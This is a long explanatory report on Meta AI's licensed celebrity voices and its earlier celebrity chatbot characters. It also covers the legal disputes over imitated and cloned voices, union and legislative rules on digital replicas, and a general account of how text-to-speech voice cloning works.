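# Meta AI's Celebrity Voices: The Five Actors Named at Meta Connect

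## What Meta announced, and what it had tried before

On 25 September 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that its AI assistant, Meta AI, could now answer people aloud and that they would be able to choose its voice. Some of the voices were ordinary computer voices, and five imitated well-known actors: Awkwafina, an American actress and rapper; Dame Judi Dench, the British actress who played M in the James Bond films; John Cena, a professional wrestler turned film actor; Keegan-Michael Key, half of the comedy duo Key & Peele; and Kristen Bell, the voice of Anna in Disney's *Frozen*. All five had given Meta permission, according to *Meta unveils star-studded AI assistants*, an AFP report in Dawn.

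Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the feature at Connect, the company's annual product event. Two years later, at Connect 2026, Meta instead presented a voice for Muse, a separate agent that carries out tasks for its user (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*).

### An assistant that had mostly been silent

Meta AI had been available for a year when Meta added voice. Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) announced its launch as a test version in the United States, inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. It ran on a version of Llama 2, Meta's large language model (a program that learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it). It could search for current information through Microsoft's Bing and make pictures from written descriptions. People could also bring it into a group chat.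 In Meta's example, friends who can't agree on a hiking trail near Santa Cruz ask the assistant for suggestions, which everyone in the chat can see.

Before September 2024, nearly all conversations with Meta AI took place in writing. According to Engadget's *Meta AI can now talk to you and edit your photos*, users could speak with it only through the Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, which have a microphone and small speakers in the frame. Wearers could ask a question and hear the answer hands-free.

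A voice assistant is software that works out what a user has said, finds or composes a reply, and speaks it aloud. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa made voice assistants familiar in the 2010s, but they handled a fairly fixed range of requests. An assistant that uses a language model takes almost any question and generates a new answer each time.

The voice therefore has to be synthetic. No actor could record every possible answer in advance, so text-to-speech software turns each written answer into audio on the spot. Engineers can make the software sound like a particular person by training it on recordings of that person, and Meta AI "had" Judi Dench's voice in this sense. If a user asks for a soup recipe in her voice, Dench hasn't read the recipe or chosen its words. CNN (2024) reported on the day of the announcement that the five had partnered with Meta to train the chatbot to replicate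 their voices, and that users would not be talking to the real actors.

### The launch

People could now talk to the assistant in Messenger, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram's direct messages (Meta, 2024). WhatsApp (2024) explained in a post the same day that users pressed a waveform button and asked a question. Meta AI could now also answer questions about a photo, such as what kind of flower it showed, and edit the photo on request.

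Zuckerberg called the voice feature "probably the biggest AI news that we have" and argued that speech would be a far more natural way to interact with AI than text. In *Meta rolls out its own version of Advanced Voice Mode* (2024), Andrew Tarantola of Digital Trends described it as a direct competitor to Google's Gemini Live and OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, which already offered spoken conversation with a chatbot. Like them, it could follow a conversation when people stuttered, corrected themselves or interrupted. Zuckerberg said the celebrity voices were there to "make this fun".

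Zuckerberg then tried the Awkwafina voice in front of the audience, asking it whether live demos were risky. It agreed that they were, calling them unpredictable and "potentially embarrassing" (SFist, 2024, drawing on CBS News). The demo went smoothly. Tarantola found the delivery a little stilted compared with OpenAI's, though much better than Siri's monotone. He did not realise whose voice it was until Zuckerberg addressed the assistant as Awkwafina. One listener's experience in a conference hall is weak evidence, but a celebrity voice loses some of its purpose if people don't recognise it.

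Meta also said that more than 400 million people were using Meta AI each month, and 185 million each week. Zuckerberg said on stage that the monthly count was "almost at 500 million", and he expected Meta AI to be the most-used AI assistant in the world by the end of the year. CNN pointed out that it was unclear how Meta measured use or how often people came back, and that more than 3 billion people opened the company's apps every day. An assistant placed inside apps of that size will pick up many casual users, which is consistent with the weekly figure being less than half the monthly one. The figures are for an assistant that people typed to, so they don't show how many wanted to hear it talk.

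### Where, and how soon

Two days before the event, Reuters reported most of the story, citing an unnamed source, in *Meta's AI chatbot to get voices of Awkwafina, Judi Dench, other celebrities*. It named all five actors and reported that generic voices would also be available and that the launch would start that week in the United States "and other English-speaking markets".

In its recap of the event, Meta (2024) said in a footnote to the sentence about the five actors that the voice updates were limited to English and to users in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This left out the United Kingdom, Judi Dench's home country. In much of Europe, Meta AI itself was not available.

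Meta was less specific about when the voices would arrive than about where. Spoken answers began to roll out on the day of the keynote. Meta wrote in its recap that the actors' voices would come "soon", and in its main announcement that users could choose among them "as this feature starts to roll out". T3's *Meta AI finally gets a voice* reported that Cena's voice was labelled "coming soon", while the other four were labelled by pitch, high for Bell and medium for Awkwafina, Dench and Key. T3 also noted that Meta had set no date for the rollout, whereas SFist reported a day later that the tool was ready to use. Meta most likely staged the release, so that some people could talk to Meta AI at once, the first four actors' voices followed as the feature spread, and Cena's came later.

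### The characters of 2023

This was Meta's second attempt to put famous people into its chat apps. The first was on 27 September 2023, when it launched Meta AI and 28 other chatbots with names, personalities and invented life stories. Meta said celebrities would "play and embody" some of them. Much like an actor's role, each of these characters had the celebrity's face but a fictional name and biography.

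Oreskovic (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just launched Meta's plan to catch up on AI*, described how the celebrity characters worked. A user opened a chat with a character in one of Meta's messaging apps and typed a question. The character replied in text, while an animated likeness of the celebrity laughed or rolled its eyes. There was no sound, though Zuckerberg said audio would follow within a year. Each celebrity character also had a profile on Instagram and Facebook. Most of the 28 characters had little information about events after 2022, but Meta made exceptions for Bru and Perry, the two sports characters played by Tom Brady and Chris Paul.

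Meta's launch post matched fourteen of the characters with celebrities.

| Celebrity | Known as | Character | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charli D'Amelio | TikTok dancer | Coco | Dance enthusiast |
| Chris Paul | Basketball player | Perry | Golfer who helps with the user's stroke |
| Dwyane Wade | Basketball player | Victor | Motivating triathlete |
| Izzy Adesanya | Mixed martial artist | Luiz | Trash-talking fighter |
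| Kendall Jenner | Model | Billie | Blunt, loyal friend |
| LaurDIY | Craft YouTuber | Dylan | Craft expert |
| MrBeast | YouTuber | Zach | Teasing older brother |
| Naomi Osaka | Tennis player | Tamika | Anime fan |
| Paris Hilton | Media personality | Amber | Detective |
| Raven Ross | Fitness instructor | Angie | Workout and meditation coach |
| Roy Choi | Chef | Max | Sous chef with cooking tips |
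| Sam Kerr | Footballer | Sally | Free-spirited friend |
| Snoop Dogg | Rapper | Dungeon Master | Host of adventure games |
| Tom Brady | American football player | Bru | Sports debater |

Some later coverage, including Android Authority's *Meta AI celebrity chatbots have been exactly as popular as you'd expect* (2024), said that all 28 characters had celebrity faces, although Meta had written only "some". The same article mentions one pairing missing from the launch list, the food writer and television host Padma Lakshmi as a travel expert called Lorena.

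A few of the roles matched what the celebrity was known for. Roy Choi cooks, and D'Amelio became famous by dancing. Others seem almost random, such as Paris Hilton's face on a detective named Amber. Giving a character a celebrity's face but a different name could also confuse people. Fortune (2023) reported on a mother who asked her nine-year-old daughter why Kendall Jenner's character was called Billie. The girl guessed that Jenner was famous and did not want people to know it was her. It had not occurred to her that Billie might be software. Within a week of the launch, Fortune (2023) also reported that D'Amelio's character had disparaged one of D'Amelio's sponsors.

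### Why Meta dropped them

The characters lasted ten months. Their Facebook and Instagram pages went offline at the end of July 2024, and Meta confirmed to the technology publication The Information that it had discontinued the characters. Meta gave no reason in its statement, but said it had taken "a lot of learnings" from building them and the assistant.

*RIP Meta's Celebrity AI Chatbots* (Siegler, 2024) reproduces the main findings of The Information's original report, *Meta Scraps Celebrity AI Chatbots That Fell Flat With Users*. None of the chatbots had attracted a large following, especially compared with the celebrities' personal accounts, and some users found them weird. Meta shut them down before its licences for the likenesses expired. Meta had also promised a second group of characters within weeks of the launch, featuring the adventurer Bear Grylls, the snowboarder Chloe Kim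 and the influencer Josh Richards, but they never appeared.

Follower counts are an indirect measure because they show how many people wanted to see a character's posts, while the product was supposed to be private conversation. Still, if the chat figures had been good, Meta would have had little reason to abandon characters it had already paid for. Siegler's explanation is that the novelty could not last because users knew they were not talking to the celebrity.

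Meta put its effort into AI Studio instead, a tool that let people build their own chatbots. Business Insider's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year* (2024) described the move as a change of focus. Users and online creators, rather than Meta, would now supply the personalities. Meta had not removed all of its own creations, however. 404 Media later found that some AI-generated profiles made by Meta were still on its platforms and would still chat, though they had posted nothing since April 2024.

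On 2 August 2024, within days of the shutdown, Fortune (2024) carried a Bloomberg report that Meta was offering actors millions of dollars for the right to record and use their voices, and was hurrying to close the deals before Connect. Dench, Awkwafina and Key were already in talks. Meta seems not to have decided yet how it would use the voices, since people who described the talks said the chatbot might serve as a digital assistant like Siri or as a friend.

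The German technology site Heise wrote in *AI: Meta wants the voices of celebrities* that it was unclear why Meta wanted celebrity voices after giving up on celebrity chatbots. One possible answer is in the article's comparison with Waze, a navigation app whose users can have a celebrity read out the directions. Drivers use Waze to find their way, and the celebrity voice is an optional extra. The 2023 chatbots had to attract users on their own. In 2024, Meta offered the voices as a setting on an assistant that, by Meta's count, hundreds of millions of people already used, and anyone who tired of Kristen Bell's voice could switch to a generic one and keep using the assistant.

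None of the five actors was on Meta's 2023 list, although Tarantola told his readers that they might remember the line-up from that earlier venture. The 2023 list leaned heavily on athletes and internet personalities, whom audiences know largely by sight. For the voices, Meta chose actors, and at least one of them, Bell, had played her most famous part by voice alone.

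## The right to a voice, and what Meta paid for

Meta reportedly offered Judi Dench and others millions of dollars for the use of their voices, although it already had ordinary computer voices and could have hired an unknown actress if it wanted an older English one. It was paying partly for fame, since an unknown actress would not have made headlines, and partly for legal permission. In the United States, famous people can sue a company that uses their voice, or in some cases a deliberate imitation of it, to sell a product.

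Actors rely on the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, likeness and, in many states, voice. State law governs this right, so the rules in California differ from those in New York. Copyright is little help here because it protects a particular recording or piece of writing. A new recording that imitates the sound of an old one does not infringe the old recording's copyright, however close the imitation.

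### Bette Midler and the Ford commercials

The leading case on imitated voices, *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, is about a car advertisement. In 1985 Ford and its advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made nineteen television commercials with popular songs of the 1970s, hoping to remind young professionals of their college days. The agency tried to hire the original singers, but in ten cases it failed and used soundalikes, according to Noonan's (1988) opinion for a federal appeals court.

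Bette Midler was one of the ten singers. The agency telephoned her manager, who asked whether the job was a commercial and then turned it down. The agency then approached Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years. It played Midler's record of "Do You Want To Dance" for Hedwig and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record". Hedwig did this well enough that many of her own friends thought they were hearing Midler. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture.

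The trial court compared this to the conduct of "the average thief" but found no legal principle against imitating a voice, and ruled for Ford. Midler appealed and won. Judge Noonan first ruled out two laws as grounds for her claim. Copyright does not protect a voice, because a voice is not a fixed work. California's publicity statute forbids using a person's "voice", but the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's.

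That left the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. In an earlier Californian case, the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher had sued a tobacco company over a commercial that showed his car. The company had changed the car's number, and his face was not visible, but some viewers recognised the car and concluded that he was endorsing the cigarettes. The court held that the company had invaded his interest in his own identity. Noonan reasoned that a voice is more personal than a car's paintwork. He inferred that Midler's voice had value to the agency because it had asked her to sing and then told Hedwig to imitate her. He wrote that this value was what the market would have paid Midler to sing the commercial herself.

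Noonan's narrow rule applies when a seller deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He said expressly that not every imitation in an advertisement breaks the law.

At trial, company officials conceded that Hedwig had imitated Midler on instruction, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The jury awarded Midler $400,000. A later jury awarded the singer Tom Waits far more over a Doritos radio commercial that imitated his raspy singing. The award at issue in Judge Boochever's opinion in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* was $2.6 million, including legal fees.

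Both cases involved singers, and Noonan thought the link between voice and identity was especially strong in song. But his main example was recognising a friend's speaking voice on the telephone after a few words, so extending the rule to an actor's speaking voice would be a small step. Meta also wanted to use the actors' names, which the right of publicity protects more clearly than their voices. A soundalike of Judi Dench would have been of little use to Meta without her name.

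### The voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson

Four months before Connect, OpenAI showed what could happen without such a deal. In May 2024 it demonstrated a new talking version of ChatGPT. Many listeners thought one of its voices, Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Johansson then said publicly that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her the previous September to voice the product and that she had declined.

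OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress, that it had not meant the voice to resemble Johansson's, and that it had cast the actress before contacting Johansson. It still withdrew Sky. SFist's report on Meta's launch left out OpenAI's account. SFist wrote that OpenAI hired a soundalike after Johansson turned it down, whereas Meta "appears to be actually paying some big-name celebrities".

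As in Midler's case, a company asked a star, the star refused, and the public then heard a voice like hers. But Young & Rubicam went looking for a soundalike because Midler had refused. If OpenAI cast its actress before Johansson refused, the refusal cannot have been the reason for choosing her. A court would also want to know what instructions the actress had received, because the Midler rule is about deliberate imitation and some people naturally sound alike. OpenAI withdrew the voice before any court had to decide.

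A company with a respectable defence can still lose a product and a lot of goodwill. Meta was negotiating with its own actors that summer, and a signed licence would let it avoid this kind of dispute.

### Two voice actors against Lovo

Midler's imitator was a person, and it is less clear whether publicity laws written for recordings and photographs apply when the imitator is software. A federal court in New York considered the question in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (Oetken, 2025).

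The voice-over actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage both sold recordings to anonymous customers on Fiverr, a website for freelance work. Lehrman's customer paid him $1,200 in 2020 and promised that the recordings were for "research purposes only". Sage's customer told her in 2019 that the scripts were tests for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company, then paid her $400. The actors say that both customers worked for Lovo, which sells text-to-speech subscriptions, and that one was its co-founder.

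The two later heard a synthetic narrator that sounded just like Lehrman on *Deadline Strike Talk*, a podcast about the Hollywood strikes. They found that Lovo was selling his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". When their lawyers complained, Lovo answered that it had permission, that the two voices sold poorly, and that it had taken them down. The actors dispute that Lovo took the voices down.

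On 10 July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether the law would give them a remedy. His decisions varied considerably by claim.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead | The Fiverr messages plausibly limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
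| New York's right of publicity | Goes ahead | The word "voice" in the statute covers a clone |
| New York consumer protection law | Goes ahead | Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights that it may not have had |
| Copyright: playing Sage's own recording in a presentation to investors | Goes ahead | Lovo allegedly copied the recording itself |
| Copyright: training the software | Dismissed, but the actors may amend it | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
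| Copyright: new speech in the cloned voices | Dismissed | Imitating the sound of a recording is not copying it |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The voices were the service the actors sold, not a mark of who was selling it |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no separate loss |

The parties fought hardest over the publicity claim. New York's law forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. In 2021 the state added a rule about digital replicas of dead performers, and Lovo argued that the law therefore did not cover replicas of the living. HHR Art Law (2025) gave this argument some support six months before the ruling, writing that nothing in the statute prohibited digital replicas of living people's voices. It also cited a 2024 US Copyright Office report that found many publicity laws "written too narrowly" for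 digital replicas.

Oetken disagreed. Shortly before the amendment, New York's highest court had held that a computer-generated image of a living person could count as a "portrait" under the existing law, so lawmakers had no need to add protection for the living. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait", since the law protects a person's identity in any medium. He thought cloning might do more harm than older forms of copying, because a short recording could be used to make a voice say anything, indefinitely. Calling the voice Kyle Snow did not protect Lovo either.

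Oetken was more cautious about trademark law. A trademark shows buyers who backs a product, and celebrities can sometimes sue under the same federal statute when a company uses their image to suggest an endorsement. Lehrman and Sage, however, were selling the sound of their voices as a service. Oetken feared that if they won on this ground, an actor could sue any newcomer who happened to sound similar. Fame would not have solved the problem. Babe Ruth's daughters lost an earlier case against the publisher of a baseball calendar because his photographs were part of the calendar's contents and did not suggest that he sponsored it. An unlicensed Judi Dench voice would fall somewhere between an endorsement and part of the product, because Meta would advertise with it and the assistant would speak in it.

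The contract claim bears most directly on Meta's negotiations. Lehrman had no agent and dealt with the buyer over chat, but he asked for a guarantee that the buyer would not use the scripts outside one research project. That exchange may turn out to help him more than his copyright. Meta and the actors' representatives also argued about terms limiting what a company may do with a voice once it has the recordings.

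### David Greene against Google

Lovo admitted whose recordings it had used, but Google denies copying anyone's voice without permission, which makes the suit against Google harder to prove.

David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, a news programme on the American public radio network NPR, for nearly a decade. In September 2024 Google added Audio Overviews to NotebookLM, its software for studying documents. The feature generates a podcast-style discussion of a user's files between two synthetic hosts, one male and one female. That autumn a former colleague emailed Greene to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google, and said he was "probably the 148th person to ask this", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Greene listened and was "completely freaked out", he told the Washington Post in an interview quoted by TheWrap. He thought he recognised his own verbal tics.

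Greene sued Google in Santa Clara County Superior Court on 23 January 2026. In the complaint in *Greene v. Google* (2026), his lawyers argue that Google trained its software on his broadcasts, or at least set out to make the male host sound like him. They rely on Midler and Waits, and bring claims under California's publicity statute and its common law. They also say Google never approached him.

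Greene has no document showing that Google used his recordings. His lawyers infer it from his fame, the likeness of the voice and the large amount of his broadcasting that Google could have obtained. They also cite listeners who noticed the resemblance independently, including a writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, who thought the male host "sounded eerily like" Greene.

The other is a test by a voice-recognition company, which compared the synthetic voice with Greene's broadcasts and gave a confidence score of 53 to 60 percent that Google had trained the software on his voice. The scale runs from minus 100 to 100, and the company treats anything above 50 as relatively strong evidence of a single speaker. It found little or no similarity between the synthetic host and other NPR presenters, which helps Greene's case because it makes it less likely that the software had only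 picked up a general public-radio manner. The company's chief executive was confident that Google had used Greene's voice.

The test uses the company's own scale, and a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent chance that Greene is right. More importantly, measuring how alike two voices are cannot easily show why they are alike. A paid actor who happened to sound very much like Greene would presumably score well too.

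Google calls Greene's suit "baseless", according to Android Authority's *NotebookLM under fire* (2026), and attributes the voice to a paid actor, according to the OECD's summary, *NPR Host Sues Google Over Alleged AI Voice Likeness Theft* (2026). If that is true, the case would resemble Midler's, because the voice would belong to the actor, just as the voice in the Ford commercial belonged to Hedwig. The statute might then not help Greene, and he would need the common-law rule, which requires some proof of deliberate imitation. Midler could point to a refused request and an instruction to copy her, but Greene says he never received a request.

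A judge has overruled Google's demurrer, in which Google argued that Greene would have no valid claim even if everything he alleged were true. Coats (2026) reported the ruling on 29 October in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*. Google must now answer Greene's claims, but nobody has yet had to prove where the voice came from.

Meta also faces claims of this kind. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that in late July 2026 the two companies asked federal judges to dismiss suits by book narrators and others who allege that the companies used their voices to develop AI systems or other voice technology. Those allegations are separate from Meta's deals with the five actors, whom it paid for their voices.

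### What is known about Meta's deals

Meta confirmed the names of the five actors and said it had their permission, but it has not published the contracts or said what it paid. It declined to comment when Bloomberg reported on the talks in August 2024, and did not answer questions from Marketplace, an American business news programme, on the day of the launch. Almost everything else publicly known about the terms comes from anonymous sources.

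Like Bloomberg, the New York Times put the sums in the millions, and reported that all of Hollywood's top talent agencies took part in the talks, according to SFist. By launch day, Marketplace's *Dame Judi Dench could be your next AI voice assistant* was describing the actors' signed contracts as multimillion-dollar deals. The order of magnitude is fairly credible because two large news organisations reported it. But none of these reports gives a figure for any one actor or says whether the five received similar amounts.

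Meta could afford the actors' fees, whatever the exact figure. SFist put the company's planned AI spending for the year at $37 billion. If each of the five had received $10 million, a guess used only to show scale, the total would have been about 0.14 percent of that.

The talks stopped and started many times because the two sides disagreed about how Meta could use the voices; money was apparently not the obstacle. According to Fortune, Meta wanted the right to use the voices in many ways, for a fixed term and within a single project. The actors' representatives wanted stricter limits.

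In ordinary voice-over work, an actor reads a script and the client pays for the recording and for an agreed use of it. Greene's lawyers told the Santa Clara County Superior Court that the price depends on the performer's name and value as a brand, where the client will use the voice, and for how long. An actor can turn down a script they dislike, but an AI assistant with a celebrity's voice works without one, and users can ask it about subjects that nobody had thought of when the actor signed the contract.

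The contract therefore has to set limits by category. It can name the product, exclude certain subjects and set an end date. According to the anonymous account, Meta was already willing to accept a time limit and use the voices in only one project, so the dispute was over how it could use them within that project. "Many uses" was a lot to ask for while Meta was still discussing whether the chatbot would be a digital assistant or a friend. An actor might be happy for her voice to read recipes and weather reports but feel differently about it keeping a lonely user company.

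When a licence's fixed term ends, Meta must renew it or withdraw the voice from users who have grown attached to it. A careful agent would also ask what happens to the recordings and the software trained on them. The public reports do not say how the contracts deal with this, or which side gave way on scope. Dench, Awkwafina and Key were all in the talks that Bloomberg described, and all three signed, so each side must have found wording it could accept.

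Matthew Belloni, who covers Hollywood for the media company Puck, told Marketplace that he imagined the actors could get out of their deals if the chatbots said things that did not suit their image. He was guessing, but a star's lawyers would probably ask for that option. Belloni saw the deals as the next stage of celebrity endorsement.

Justine Bateman, a filmmaker and former actress who founded an organisation that certifies films made without AI, objected to the whole idea. She argued that an actor has only a body, a voice and choices, and found it "repulsive" to give a voice away so that it could "say anything to anybody". A tightly drafted contract would answer part of this objection by letting the actor rule some things out, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks an actor's job is to choose the words or how to say them.

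### The union's terms

While individual actors were negotiating, SAG-AFTRA, the main American union for film and television performers, had also agreed on terms with Meta, according to Fortune's anonymous sources. Fortune did not report what those terms were. The agreement came a year after actors had gone on strike, partly over AI, and many in the profession feared losing work to it.

SAG-AFTRA has published a different agreement that gives some idea of what the union cares about. In January 2024 it announced a deal with Replica Studios, a company that makes synthetic voices for video games, and it released the full text after many members reacted angrily. GameSpot's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members* reported that the deal, which the union called "experimental", lasted one year and covered only "linear scripted content", meaning lines written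 in advance. Using the voices in a game that generates its own dialogue required a separate negotiation.

Everything Meta AI says is generated, so Meta needed the type of use that the union had held back from the Replica deal. Meta could hardly have copied that contract. The Replica terms don't show what Meta signed, but they suggest why talks about "many uses" might have gone slowly.

The union's 2023 contract with film and television producers is more helpful on consent and payment. In its summary of the rules for studios, the voice-cloning company Respeecher (2026) distinguished two kinds of digital replica. A producer makes an employment-based replica with the performer's participation, as part of a job. An independently created replica comes from existing material, without the performer taking part. To use a replica in scenes the actor did not perform, a producer needs explicit, signed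 consent, and the contract also requires notice and clear payment terms.

This contract does not cover voice assistants either. Under its definitions, however, the five Meta voices would look more like employment-based replicas, because Meta sought the right to record the actors as well as to use their voices. Lehrman and Sage also made recordings for a paying client, which they say broke its promises about what the recordings were for.

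### New rules for replicas

California, where much of the film industry works, passed a law on digital replica contracts in September 2024, about a week before Connect. Since January 2025, the law has covered clauses that let a company use a digital replica in place of work someone would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it does not describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

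Because of the third condition, the law mostly protects people with less bargaining power than Judi Dench. A film star's lawyers can agree to a vague clause if they think the fee is worth it. The first condition is also hard to apply to a voice assistant, since no actor would otherwise have answered millions of strangers' questions in person. The law would have been more useful to someone like Lehrman, if he had lived in California and signed later.

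U.S. senators introduced the NO FAKES Act in July 2024 and again in April 2025. The bill proposed a national right for people to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. It was meant to fill a gap shown by the Lovo ruling, in which the voice actors' federal claims over the cloned voices failed and their strongest claims came from New York law.

In 2026, more than 80 performers, including Nicola Coughlan, Hugh Bonneville and Matt Lucas, backed Save Our Voices, a British campaign for a legal right in one's own voice, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). In August the group sent an open letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and started a petition to write that right into statute. Peter Caulfield, a founder of the campaign, argued that government policy lets AI companies profit from cloned voices without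 permission and leaves everyone else open to identity theft.

The campaigners say that software can now clone a voice convincingly in about three seconds. They also cite research in which 28 percent of British adults believed that a voice-cloning scam had targeted them. Some of them may be mistaken, since a victim may not be able to tell a clone from a human impersonator. Fraud is also a separate problem from unpaid commercial use, since a licensing rule is unlikely to deter a swindler.

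The campaign also points to a limit of Dench's deal with Meta, which binds only the parties who signed it. The contract can stop Meta from using her voice in ways she has not agreed to, but it cannot stop another company from cloning her voice from old films. A statutory right would apply to that company too. Denmark has already passed such a law, The News International reported. The law gives people ownership of their face, body and voice, and lets them demand the removal of unauthorised AI copies and seek compensation.

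### Faces without a contract

Meta did not extend its caution about the five voices to likenesses in general. In July 2026 it released Muse Image, an image-generation model separate from the Muse agent. It also added a feature to Meta AI that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into an AI-generated image. Meta did not notify that person. Anyone who objected had to find the setting and switch it off, Axios reported in *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*.

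This reverses the arrangement behind the celebrity voices. Meta needed Awkwafina's permission before it could offer her voice, and it negotiated over what that permission covered. With Muse Image, Meta treated an adult's silence as consent and paid nothing.

People had worried about this sort of default before. In the week of the 2024 launch, many Facebook and Instagram users shared a block of text declaring that they did not consent to Meta using their posts for AI. SFist explained that the text had no effect. To opt out, users had to email the company.

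Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, called Muse Image an "egregious invasion" of privacy. CAA, one of Hollywood's largest talent agencies, said that nobody should use a person's name, image, likeness or voice without "clear, documented consent", and that artists should be able to set their own terms and monitor how others use their work. SAG-AFTRA told its members and other Instagram users to opt out, and posted instructions.

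Meta answered that the tool had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people, but this did not address the complaint that Meta should have asked first. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Axios that the company was receiving a lot of feedback and was "being thoughtful about what the next steps for that product should be". Meta had not changed the policy when Axios published its report.

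## How recordings become a voice that can say anything

The contracts gave Meta the right to record the actors. Its engineers then had to turn those recordings into software that could answer any question in the actors' voices.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a user who has chosen Dench's voice taps the waveform button in WhatsApp and asks how long to boil an egg. In the classic design for a talking assistant, which engineers call a cascade, three programs handle the question in turn.

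The speech recogniser comes first and turns the sound into text. It converts the microphone signal into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. A neural network trained on recordings and their transcripts then predicts the words. The software also has to work out when the user has finished, which is hard because people pause mid-sentence. Meta's 2026 recogniser, Muse Voice Transcribe, does both jobs with one model. According to DataNorth's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe*, it marks the end of a turn with extra tokens (the small units of text that a language model handles) in the same stream as the words.

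The language model receives the transcript and writes an answer, such as "Soft-boiled eggs take about 6 minutes." It would write much the same answer if the user had typed the question. Meta could instruct the model to write in a certain style, but that would change the words, not the sound of the voice.

Text-to-speech software then turns the answer into audio. It expands "6 min." into "six minutes" and converts the words into phonemes, the separate sounds of a language, of which English has about forty. The software predicts how long each phoneme should last and how the pitch should rise and fall, and uses these predictions to produce a new spectrogram. Finally, a vocoder converts the spectrogram into a sound wave that the phone can play.

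Only this last program uses Dench's recordings, as examples of how she sounds. She never said the line about eggs, and no technician spliced it together from her sessions. Older speech software did join recorded fragments, which is partly why satnavs used to sound jerky in the middle of a street name.

None of Meta's launch announcements named the system that made the five voices, and the company does not seem to have named it since. SlashGear's *Celebrity Voices Like John Cena And Awkwafina Headline Meta's Latest AI Upgrades* described the voice feature as an evolution of earlier Meta audio technology "like Voicebox", but that was the reporter's wording, and the article quoted nobody from Meta to support it. There is better evidence for the cascade itself. In April 2025 Meta added an experimental voice mode to its Meta AI app and said it generated speech directly instead of reading out written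 responses, so the ordinary voice mode presumably did read them out.

### Separating the speaker from the words

To clone a voice, engineers need recordings with matching transcripts. In a studio session, the actor reads a script that covers many combinations of sounds, along with questions, exclamations, lists, numbers and names. The engineers cut the recording into short clips and pair each with its text. LJ Speech, a collection researchers have long used to build single-voice systems, contains about 24 hours of one woman reading from books. Meta has not said how long its five actors spent recording.

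A modern system learns to speak from more than these clips. Engineers first train a general model on thousands of hours of speech by many people, so that it can pronounce almost anything in some voice. They then need a way to specify which voice it should use.

One common method uses a second network, a speaker encoder, which converts a clip of speech into a list of a few hundred numbers called a speaker embedding. Engineers train the encoder on pairs of clips, adjusting it so that two clips of the same person produce similar lists and clips of different people produce dissimilar ones. Because the two clips of one person usually contain different sentences, the encoder has to capture what stays the same from one sentence to the next, such as pitch range, the resonance of the throat and mouth, accent, or a rasp.

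The general text-to-speech model takes two inputs, the text and the speaker's list of numbers, and predicts the audio:

audio = f(text, speaker)

In training, the engineers compare each prediction with the real recording and adjust the model to reduce the difference. With enough speakers in the data, the model learns to use the text to determine which sounds to make and the embedding to determine how a particular person makes them. Meta can then combine Dench's embedding with new text to produce a new sentence in her voice, or keep the text and swap in John Cena's embedding so that he appears to give the same advice about eggs.

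The separation is never perfect. An embedding can also capture the effects of the microphone, the echo of the room or the speaker's mood that day. If every clip of an actor came from a solemn drama, the software might encode solemnity as part of the voice and read even a recipe solemnly.

Some newer systems have no separate speaker encoder. Engineers give the model a short sample of someone speaking, with its transcript, and the model generates further speech that fits the sample. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning because the model was not trained on recordings of that person.

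### Why a few seconds is not enough

British campaigners for a right in one's own voice say that software can clone a voice convincingly from about three seconds of sound. That is plausibly enough for a resemblance. But it leaves unclear why Meta would need studio sessions, since Dench's films, which date back to the 1960s, already contain far more of her voice than that.

At 150 words a minute, three seconds of speech holds seven or eight words, or perhaps thirty phonemes. People pronounce a phoneme differently depending on the sounds next to it. English has about forty phonemes, which could form up to 1,600 pairs, though not all of them occur. A three-second sample contains at most about thirty of those pairs, all spoken in a single mood. An hour of speech contains around 36,000 phonemes, enough to include most pairs many times.

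When the sample doesn't show how the speaker would say something, the model relies on similar-sounding people in its training data. This is usually good enough for an ordinary sentence, but it works less well for the habits that make a famous voice recognizable, such as the way Dench's voice catches or how Awkwafina drags out a word she finds ridiculous. Fans know these habits from hours of listening, but a short sample may not include any of them.

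With hours of recordings, engineers can go beyond the embedding and fine-tune the model by continuing its training on only one actor's speech. This adjusts the whole network to how that person speaks, including their timing and sentence stress. If the training goes on too long, the model gets worse at sentences unlike those in the script.

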